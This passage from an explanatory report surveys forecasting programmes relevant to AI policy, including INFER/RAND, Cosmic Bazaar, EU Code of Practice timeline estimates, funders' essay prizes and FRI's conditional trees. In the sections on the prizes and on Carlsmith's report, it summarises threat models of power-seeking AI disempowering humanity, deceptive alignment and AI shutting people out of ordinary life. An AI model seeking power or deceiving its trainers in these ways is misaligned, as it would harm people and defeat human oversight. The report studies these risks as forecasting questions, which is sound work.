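In January 2022 Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk (INFER, 2022). The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland ran it with Cultivate Labs. The Defense Department funds the laboratory, but according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* the money for the programme came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms that would help to answer policymakers' questions. INFER kept people inside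 and outside government on separate sites, and its organisers hoped to add classified sites.

INFER moved to RAND in February 2024, and by September it had become the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024). Its forecasts with government users covered topics such as which countries would lead in AI research, microelectronics and software, and which would attract and keep the skilled people they needed.

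The RAND Forecasting Initiative's own report, *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), gives the best description of how people used the programme's forecasts. In 2024 its site published 124 questions and collected 32,565 forecasts. Two of the programme's projects that year concerned AI.

One project asked how soon China could make advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto chips, and how American export controls were affecting its strategy. RAND researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. Ying Yi Dang, a fellow on the project, said the results would "help inform proposed policy actions". In the other project, an unnamed government body collected forecasts on several security questions, including China's AI technology, to make decision makers more aware of unlikely events with large effects.

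The RAND Forecasting Initiative does not say whether any of these questions were conditional. Conditional questions would have suited the lithography project, but the answers would have been hard to interpret. Suppose forecasters gave China a 30% chance of making the tools by 2030 if the United States tightened its controls and 20% if it did not. Tighter controls might backfire by driving China to invest more in its own machines. Or the gap might be a selection effect, because Washington might tighten controls mainly when China seemed close to success, and the controls could still work. An official would need the forecasters' reasons to choose between these explanations, and the site did collect written reasons with most forecasts.

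The second project is graded "commissioned" because a government body asked for the forecasts. The first project's immediate users were RAND researchers, whose planned proposals were still far from reaching officials. The overview reports growth in forecasts, comments and "upvotes". It also shows that a selected group of 50 forecasters beat the rest of the crowd throughout the 2024 season, which is evidence of accuracy. It does not identify any decision that anyone made or changed because of the forecasts, and no public record links a conditional forecast from Foretell, INFER or RAND to an American decision on AI.

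The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving a read-only archive with no reason given for the closure. The archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, of which 298 have scores. That averages about 490 forecasts per question, though many were updates by the same people. Outsiders can still check how well the crowd did on each scored question, which they can't do in most of the cases so far, but the archive has no record of who read the forecasts.

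RAND still sees value in the method. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that intelligence analysts would make better judgements about the future by combining forecasting with the structured techniques they already use. They are writing for the same audience that INFER had hoped to serve four years earlier, and they evidently think it still needs persuading.

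### Cosmic Bazaar and the British government

The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament inside the civil service, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Living Library's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, which reprints part of an article in The Economist, reports that in the first year 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. Only about 200 took part regularly. The tournament had 30 to 40 questions open at a time, on subjects such as an invasion of Taiwan, and forecasters could use only public information.

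The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees standards in British intelligence analysis, runs the tournament. In February 2023 the organisers of the tournament and its American counterpart agreed to ask both crowds the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. INFER (2023) said that the two programmes would look for early warnings and for where the crowds agreed or disagreed.

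The design was good because the rule about public information gave civil servants no advantage from secret information, so a difference between the crowds would reflect how they reasoned. If officials gave an event 55% and outsiders gave it 30%, a minister would not know who was right but would have reason to question the civil service's assumptions. The exercise was small, though. When INFER closed its half on 1 January 2024, none of the top twelve forecasters in its rankings had answered more than six questions, and AI was only one of three subjects. The announcement did not mention conditional questions or promise to publish the comparison.

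Cosmic Bazaar counts as "commissioned", because the government built it and sets the questions. Some of its forecasts quite likely count as "consulted" too, since its purpose is to improve the advice that ministers receive, but that advice is not public. No published British decision on AI is based on a conditional forecast from Cosmic Bazaar.

The Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, said in 2026 that it advises a minister's team. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the work concerns AI or involves conditional forecasts. If it does both, it would be graded "consulted", with the Swift Centre's own statement as the only evidence.

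The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, is more visibly connected to AI forecasts. It helps produce the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition cites FRI's work in general.

### Scenarios with and without probabilities

Bengio's foreword to that edition mentions both scenarios and forecasts, which give a government different information. A scenario describes one way events could go, and it becomes a forecast only when somebody says how likely it is. A scenario can also be the condition in a conditional forecast, such as a forecast of what would happen to jobs if that scenario occurred.

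Officials often prefer scenarios without probabilities, because they can prepare for several futures without having to defend a number. The main reason to estimate probabilities anyway, given by Page and colleagues, is that a policy that works tolerably in every scenario costs more than one designed for a single scenario. Designing for one scenario therefore makes more sense as that scenario becomes more likely.

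By contrast, Sarma and colleagues advise American planners to use forecasts to organise scenarios, and to spend less effort on the exact probability than on serious possibilities for which nobody has prepared. Instead of a probability, they suggest triggers, which are observable events that would make officials reconsider, such as AI completing without help software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

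Triggers let officials postpone an argument about likelihood, but officials still need conditional forecasts. To choose a trigger, someone has to judge how much more dangerous the world would be once it is met. A trigger is also useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If a new licensing system takes two years to set up and the harm would probably follow the trigger within one, officials should start work before the trigger is met, based on a forecast.

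The study by Karger and colleagues combines the two approaches by assigning probabilities to scenarios and then forecasting outcomes within them. Its three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI is better than people at most tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

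On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were more sceptical and gave the slow scenario 45%. Participants were told that the scenarios described AI's abilities and that regulation or habit could delay its use. Each economist's forecast for the rapid scenario therefore includes an unstated guess about how fast employers would adopt the technology, and a government that planned to speed up adoption would have to adjust the forecast.

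The study is clearly relevant to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects the US labour force decades ahead. The comparison below is for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Around 2030 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, baseline | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Economists, slow scenario | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 59.3% | 55.0% |
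| CBO projection | 62.4% | 62.1% |

The CBO's figures are averages for 2025–2029 and 2046–2050, while the economists forecast the start of 2030 and of 2050, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, the economists' forecast for 2050 is 3.8 points below the CBO's, and their forecast if AI progress is slow is still 2.9 points below it. Without the conditional forecasts, a budget official could not have seen that about three quarters of the gap is unrelated to expectations of faster AI progress.

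Karger and colleagues also estimate how many people AI would take out of the labour force. The 2050 participation rate is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is some 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They warn in a footnote that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate the effect of AI. A country in which AI advances quickly might also have lighter regulation, for instance, which could itself affect employment.

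The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario, the middle 80% of the distribution for 2050 ran from just under 45% to nearly 65%, which is above today's rate. A treasury that planned only for 55% would overlook other outcomes in the distribution, which range from no visible effect to tens of millions of workers leaving the workforce.

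The part of the survey most useful to a legislature dealt with policies. Participants forecast how much each of six proposals would change economic growth and participation, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario. The second answer depends on two conditions at once, a law and a state of technology. In symbols, with "rate" standing for the participation rate, it is

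(rate, given rapid AI and the policy) − (rate, given rapid AI and no policy)

Asking for the change directly discourages selection effects, as OpenAI's wording did. Participants also said which proposals they supported. Among economists, 71.8% favoured retraining workers for AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. An official who quoted these opinions as forecasts of what works would be misusing them, since someone may support a policy for its fairness while expecting it to reduce growth.

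The study does not yet have a grade for government use. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago issued it as a working paper, and Ezra Karger works there, but the paper includes the usual notice that its views are not the bank's. A seminar at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is not enough to grade the study as "consulted". The only documented borrowing is the study's use of the CBO's published projections.

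### The forecasts that the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union has gone further and made forecasting part of its rules. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Signing a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission made final in July 2025, covers those risks.

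A company that signs must write a framework with risk tiers, which are similar to the capability thresholds in the companies' own policies. For each risk with tiers, the framework must contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts that several companies produce together. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

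Companies can satisfy the Code with either a date range or probabilities for several dates, but the probabilities are much easier to check later. Suppose a company writes "between 2026 and 2030" and crosses the tier in mid-2027. The range was correct, but it was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong, and nobody can score it without a stated confidence level. Another company gives a 25% chance of crossing by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028. If it also crosses in mid-2027, its Brier scores for the three dates are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.06, which a regulator can compare with its rivals' scores.

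The required estimate is a baseline forecast of when the company will cross a tier, and it does not compare courses of action. The assumptions a company must list could make the forecast conditional. For example, a company could write that the date holds only if it keeps using its latest models for research. The Code also calls for a description of the safeguards each tier needs, so a company can compare the forecast date with the time it needs to build them. Anthropic faced the same timing problem under its earlier policy.

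The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, may see forecasts that are never made public. The Code protects confidential business information and treats the future plans that companies report as subject to change.

It was unclear whether the AI Office could make much use of the estimates. In a statement published with the final text, the independent experts who led the drafting warned that the office's staff were excellent but few and always working to urgent deadlines, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI and work out what it meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with technical experience of the most advanced models, and cited Britain's AI Security Institute as proof that a government can hire such people.

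A taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed how to produce the estimates. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary of its third meeting, reports that participants considered combining different companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. This would help a small office, but only if it combined them in the right way. Take five companies that each put the chance of crossing a tier by the end of 2027 at 30%. The average is 30%. A regulator usually cares more about when the first company crosses, and if the five are independent the chance that at least one does so is

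1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The companies are not independent, because they use similar methods and buy similar chips, so the true figure lies between 30% and 83%, a range that an average would hide. Companies also define their own tiers, so five estimates may refer to five different events.

The forecasts the EU requires count as "commissioned" because an authority asked for them, even though the companies pay for and produce them. No published AI Office decision refers to any of these forecasts. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which covers the July meeting, does not mention the pooled forecasts.

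That meeting discussed a subject that depends on conditional forecasts, although the summary contains no probabilities. Some companies' frameworks include "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one, on the argument that its own release would then add little danger. For example, if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% after the competitor's release and 2.1% if the company follows, the company can truthfully call its contribution small. But if ten companies in turn make the same calculation and each adds 0.1 percentage points, the risk rises to 3% without any of them breaking its own rule. The AI Office told the companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

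## Two funders' prizes for arguments about the probability of AI catastrophe

Two philanthropic funders published the probabilities behind their own AI grants and offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds. Both asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

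### The Future Fund's 15%

The FTX Future Fund was a charity financed by FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100m that year, and possibly $1bn. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, opened the contest on 23 September with *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. He wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that others had not examined closely enough, and that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

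Beckstead defined AGI as AI that would transform the world as much as systems that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He gave his position on three questions and the amounts he would pay for arguments that changed it.

| Question | Beckstead's forecast | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5m for moving it beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | 3% or 75% |
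| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The forecasts were his own, not necessarily his colleagues', and he described them as odds at which he would be willing to bet either way. He published no figure for AGI by 2070, but one can be worked out from his description of his forecast. He thought the chance of AGI arriving in a given year would fall steadily to half its 2022 level by 2100. If the chances add up to 60% by 2100, they come to 20% by 2043, as in the table, and about 42% by 2070. So his baseline forecast of a catastrophe from AGI built by 2070 was 42% × 15%, or about 6%.

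The upper bound was harder to reach than the lower one. Evidence changes a forecast by multiplying the odds, p / (1 − p), by a factor that measures how strong the evidence is. Moving the forecast from 15% to 3% meant dividing the odds by 5.7, while moving it to 75% meant multiplying them by 17. The prize was $1.5m in both cases, but a sceptic needed evidence only a third as strong as that needed by someone arguing that catastrophe was likely.

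Beckstead paid only for large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. One reader objected that two essays might each move Beckstead halfway to a bound, leaving it unclear who should win, and proposed paying in proportion to the change. Another replied that an essay moving a funder a tenth as far is worth only about a hundredth as much, because it alters a tenth as many decisions and improves each by a tenth as much.

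Beckstead came closer than most funders to committing in advance to act on a forecast when he published the bounds and said that a probability outside them would significantly alter the fund's thinking. He did not say which grants the fund would make at 7% or at 35%, so an outsider could have checked whether he paid the prize but not whether he changed the fund's giving.

Beckstead admitted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge that this was a mistake, so he planned for Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to select a panel of superforecasters to read some of the most popular or nominated entries. If Beckstead and his colleagues refused a large prize to someone the panel thought had earned it, the fund would pay that person $200,000 or more, with at most one such award per question. The panel could not change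 the fund's 15% estimate. Beckstead compared it to "a lay jury", since superforecasters had proved their skill only on shorter-term questions.

The contest never reached that stage. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned on the 10th, seven weeks after the announcement and six weeks before the deadline (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead later added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes, and suggested that entrants send their work to Open Philanthropy.

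### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy held its own contest partly so that this work would not go to waste. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked two of the Future Fund's three questions: the probability of AGI by 2043, and the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The prizes were much smaller than the Future Fund's, totaling $225,000, with $50,000 for each of the two best essays.

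Open Philanthropy published the range of views among its judges, who were all employees, rather than a single forecast. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI at between about 5% and 50%. The second range is wider than the gap between Beckstead's bounds for a $500,000 prize, 7% and 35%. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore already disagreed by an amount that would have significantly altered the Future Fund's thinking. A 5% chance may be enough to justify a large AI programme, in which case an essay that moved a judge from 50% to 5% might change few grants.

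Essays did not have to move a judge's forecast past a set bound. Two thirds of an essay's mark depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts. An essay could also succeed by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution without changing the central estimate. For example, one judge might be certain that the risk is 15%, and another might think it equally likely to be 0% or 30%. Both would answer 15%, but only the second has a reason to pay for research into which figure is right.

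The funder promised to screen every entry without knowing who had written it, then choose at least 24 finalists. The Future Fund had not planned to read everything, and a commenter had warned it that good ideas from unknown writers would go unnoticed. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners:

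- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI's abilities that leaves safety methods behind.
- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the default chance of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pretends to share its trainers' aims, below 1%.
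- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) used comparable classes of past events to estimate a starting probability for an AI takeover.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that training AI to imitate people probably carries no existential risk.
- Alex Bates ($25,000) argued that estimates of AI risk look lower once they allow properly for uncertainty about each step.

Five of the six were about the danger of AGI and one was about when it would arrive. The essay on markets drew the most criticism from readers. It inferred investors' expectations from interest rates, because people who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, and lower saving raises rates. One critic replied that news of transformative AI might make people more eager to invest, which would push rates down. Another thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI, and that the open question was whether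 they were right.

All the winners were more sceptical of the danger than the funder, and some readers took this to mean that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. One was upset that it seemed to be losing its sense of urgency at the worst possible time. Schukraft answered that he would not read the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own position, so he would expect sceptical winners whether or not anyone had changed their mind. He had also written that the judges did not endorse every argument and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected.

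Readers then asked which essays had changed a judge's estimate, and by how much. Open Philanthropy had published its judges' forecasts from before the contest, so it could easily have answered by publishing a second set afterwards. Neither the announcement nor Schukraft's reply included one.

Open Philanthropy gave FRI a further $75,000 for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated the chances of human extinction. Schukraft called its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The superforecasters estimated a much lower risk from AI than the experts did, and debate did little to narrow the gap.

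Open Philanthropy considered using outside judges, who might have been more willing to say that the funder was wrong, but decided not to because outsiders would find it harder to represent the views that the essays were supposed to change. Schukraft acknowledged the danger of groupthink and said he was working on a separate project with people who disagreed with the funder about AI risk.

### Joe Carlsmith's six premises

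Both funders had drawn on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith first made it public in April 2021 as part of Open Philanthropy's investigations into its own assumptions, though *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* presents the conclusions as his personal views. Beckstead called Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable" but said the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably change his own forecast if someone showed that Carlsmith's probabilities should be much higher or lower.

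Carlsmith split the danger into six premises, all about the period to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The chance of catastrophe is then the product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do the same. They reviewed the report separately, then discussed it as a team. The combined figures are the medians of their final forecasts in May 2023.

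| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI that can plan and act is feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Some unsafe systems seek power over people and do great damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
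| 5. The problem grows until humanity loses all power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, his original estimate, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, about 1/25 of his original estimate.

Modest changes to each premise can change the total a lot. If Carlsmith had given each of his first five premises ten percentage points less, his total would have been 1.8%, and with ten points more it would have been 12%. Beckstead's 15% assumed that AGI had arrived, so it depended only on the last five premises. An essay that persuaded him to cut each of them by a seventh, such as from 70% to 60%, would have lowered his estimate to 6.9% and won $500,000 from the Future Fund.

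Most of the gap comes from the last three premises. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three would all hold. Multiplying the first four premises together gives similar chances that power-seeking AI does at least $1 trillion of damage, 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. A funder who wanted to prevent such damage would have had almost equal reason to act on either forecast. The big disagreement is over whether people could then contain the problem. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that they would fail, and the superforecasters gave 5%.

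The sixth premise is that permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Unlike the others, it depends largely on what makes a future valuable, and Carlsmith considered it substantially a question of ethics. A record of accurate forecasts does not especially qualify someone to judge it. Without that premise, the gap shrinks from a factor of 25 to a factor of 10.

Splitting a claim into a long chain of steps can make it seem too unlikely, an error critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, and may forget to assume that all the previous steps have come true. Someone who cautiously gives each of six steps 80% ends up at 26%, even if they would have called the whole story likely. Carlsmith replied in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things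 must all be true. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also with premises that lead to the conclusion that there will be no catastrophe.

The superforecasters' answers show some of this effect. When asked directly for an overall probability, they said 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Part of the gap may arise because combining a group's answers to each step before multiplying ignores that people who worry about one step tend to worry about the next. For example, if one forecaster gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each, their own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%.

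Good Judgment also asked directly, without the chain, how likely existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters said 6%. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, almost the same as the 42% implied by Beckstead's forecast, so they disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after AGI arrived.

| Source of the superforecasters' figure | Catastrophe, if powerful AI arrives by 2070 |
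|---|---|
| Product of the last five premises | 0.3% |
| Overall forecast of 1%, divided by the 80% for premise 1 | 1.25% |
| Direct question, with catastrophe by 2200 | 6% |

Some of the spread is justified, because the last question allows 130 more years and defines powerful AI differently. But under the Future Fund's rules, Beckstead would have owed $500,000 to whoever persuaded him to adopt the 6%, and $1.5m to whoever persuaded him to adopt either of the others.

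### What Open Philanthropy did with the gap

The Future Fund started the superforecasters' review, and Open Philanthropy took over paying for it after FTX collapsed. The review put the probability of catastrophe at a fifth of the original estimate by Open Philanthropy's own researcher, and a tenth or less of his revised one.

Carlsmith published the results and said that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where they had little track record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. This gives his doubt some support on the speed of AI progress, but it is little evidence about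 whether people could contain AI.

Carlsmith also pointed out that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The more he expected the superforecasters' forecast to be lower than his, the less that result should have changed his estimate, but he still can't ignore it. If a higher forecast would have raised his estimate, a lower one has to reduce it. Suppose he started at 10% and thought it 80% likely that their forecast would be lower than his. If a higher forecast would have moved him to 14%, a lower one should move him to 9%, because 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9% is 10%. He hadn't written down his expectation beforehand, but thought he would have called a lower forecast more likely.

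This is a recorded change in one researcher's belief, which is more than most of the other cases have, but it isn't a change in a decision. Neither Carlsmith's account nor the contest announcement links a grant to the superforecasters' 1% or gives a figure that would have led Open Philanthropy to spend less on AI. The review counts as "commissioned" and "cited", but no public document shows that the people who set the AI budget weighed it.

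Both contests asked for the chance of catastrophe given AGI, a condition no funder controls, but not how much a grant would reduce that chance, so even an agreed probability would have left part of the funding decision open. A reader made this point to Beckstead in 2022, arguing that it would be easier to change his estimate of the cost of making AI safe by a factor of ten than to move the probability from 15% to 1.5%, and that either change would have the same effect on the value of a grant. If $100m removes a hundredth of a 15% risk, it lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points. If it removes only a thousandth, it lowers the risk by 0.015 points, the same as removing a hundredth of a 1.5% risk. Beckstead answered that the prize was an experiment, and that he had begun with questions the fund could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

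## Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants and the closing of its fund

Open Philanthropy's essay contest was a small part of its spending on forecasts. It also paid for INFER, the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report and several of FRI's studies, and it eventually ran a separate Forecasting Fund. The fund closed in March 2026, a few months after the foundation became Coefficient Giving. That spring, people who work in forecasting argued publicly about whether the money had ever improved a decision.

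### How the grantmakers use forecasts

Coefficient Giving writes that its grantmakers often put probabilities on the outcomes of their grants, to test and refine their judgement. A grantmaker might give a research group a 70% chance of publishing its results within two years. If the grantmaker gives ten outcomes a 70% chance and about seven happen, colleagues have some reason to trust the forecasts. If only three happen, the grantmaker has been too optimistic and can correct for it.

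Each of these forecasts is conditional on the foundation making the grant, so nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened without it. Suppose the research group would have had a 65% chance of publishing without the money. The grant then raised the chance by five percentage points, but the grantmaker's score for the 70% forecast would be the same if the grant had raised the chance by 60. Scoring these forecasts can show a foundation which of its staff are overconfident, but not which grants made a difference.

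The Forecasting Fund aimed to spread the use of forecasting, especially among people dealing with risks from AI and biotechnology. Coefficient Giving says that people in national security and public health often make major decisions based on intuition or vague words, and that nobody can tell whether "probably" means 60% or 90%. The fund paid for forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects that promoted the use of forecasts in high-stakes decisions.

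### Conditional trees

Forecasting researchers had put most of their effort into finding accurate forecasters and much less into choosing what to ask them. FRI worked on choosing questions from May 2022 to October 2023, in a project funded by Open Philanthropy that produced 75 questions about AI and human extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how FRI got these questions from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters.

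Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the probability of extinction by 2100. FRI defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewer then asked for events that the person thought were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and that would greatly raise the person's probability of extinction. The person chose the best one, gave a new probability assuming it had happened, and moved on to a later date and another event. Each branch of the resulting tree is a conditional forecast.

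FRI's staff then turned the answers into questions with precise criteria. FRI had found some of the experts through its funders' recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, so the questions reflect the concerns of people who were already worried. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the danger, spent about a minute on each question. FRI used their answers, along with rankings by five colleagues standing in for worried experts, to pick a short list. The superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list, and eleven experts answered three or six questions each.

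To rank the questions, FRI calculated the value of information (VOI). If U is extinction by 2100 and c is the event in the question, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability lies from another:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is the improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from replacing q with p, if p is right. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal. So VOI is the improvement in log score that someone expects from learning the answer to the question.

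A person who is almost certain that AI won't cause extinction has little to gain from any answer. To compare people fairly, FRI divided each person's VOI by the most that person could gain, which is what they would get from learning U itself:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The result is the share of someone's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

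The top question for 2030 for both superforecasters and experts was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people in some country out of ordinary life. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. One superforecaster's answers show how the formula works.

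| Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.1% |
| The event happens by 2030 | 0.5% |
| Extinction, if the event happens | 10% |
| Extinction, if it does not (implied by the other three) | 0.05% |

The first term of the VOI is 0.005 × 0.367, or 0.00183, and the second is 0.00015, for a total of 0.00198. The maximum for someone who starts with a 0.1% estimate of extinction risk is 0.0079, so the question would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty. The score is high even though the event has only a 1 in 200 chance, because half of the extinction risk this person sees comes from worlds where it happens.

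The other seven superforecasters disagreed. On average they gave the event an 18% chance, but three said it would not change their forecast of extinction at all, and one would have lowered it. The group's average score was 3.55%. Without the eighth forecaster it would have been about 0.5%, and the question would have dropped from first to fifth of the eight that superforecasters rated for 2030. On average, the superforecasters would multiply the risk by 13 if the event happened, but one would multiply it by 100 and the other seven would, on average, leave it unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues kept the averages because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable for research, but an official who saw only the 13 would be misled about what most of the group thought.

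FRI compared 13 of its questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and nine of the 13 beat all ten.

| Question | Where it came from | Average share of superforecasters' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts judge that the world's response has not reduced the danger | Interviews | 6.34% |
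| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor by 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |

Even the best question would leave more than 90% of the uncertainty unresolved. The ninefold average advantage for 2030 is also less impressive than it sounds, because people on the platforms mostly forecast events that matter in themselves and nobody there was trying to write informative questions. Only the sceptical superforecasters made the full comparison. The experts rated just two platform questions, and the one on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040 came third of the 13 questions they saw.

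Superforecasters and experts sometimes changed their forecasts in opposite directions in response to the same condition. The experts' top question was whether there would still be no "aligned" AGI, one that reliably does what people intend, by 2070. If the answer were yes, the experts would have raised their forecast of extinction by about half on average. The superforecasters would have lowered theirs, perhaps because they thought that a lack of aligned AGI probably meant there was no AGI at all.

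Forecasters also found conditional forecasts hard to give. Their first answers often contradicted their own baselines, and FRI's survey prompted them to revise.

A further difficulty for funders is that FRI's measure concerns beliefs rather than decisions. Suppose a foundation pays for AI safety work whenever it thinks the risk of extinction is above 1%. The average expert started at 17%, gave the 2030 event a 37% chance, and would have gone to about 32% if it happened. The formula for baselines then gives about 8% if it doesn't. A foundation that shared these views would fund the work either way, so the answer wouldn't affect its decision, however much it revealed about the risk. For the superforecaster who started at 0.1%, the same answer would determine whether to fund the work, since 10% is above the threshold and 0.05% is below it. The judges in Open Philanthropy's contest, who put the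 risk given AGI at 5% to 50%, were probably closer to the experts.

A high score also doesn't mean that a funder should try to prevent the event, because FRI allowed any link between an event and extinction, causal or not. The questions therefore show what to watch for. FRI planned to ask separately which policies would reduce the risk, and then to ask officials whether the answers were useful. The 2025 epidemic study addressed the question about policies. The trees count as "commissioned", and nobody has publicly linked a grant to any of the 75 questions.

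### The call for harder benchmarks

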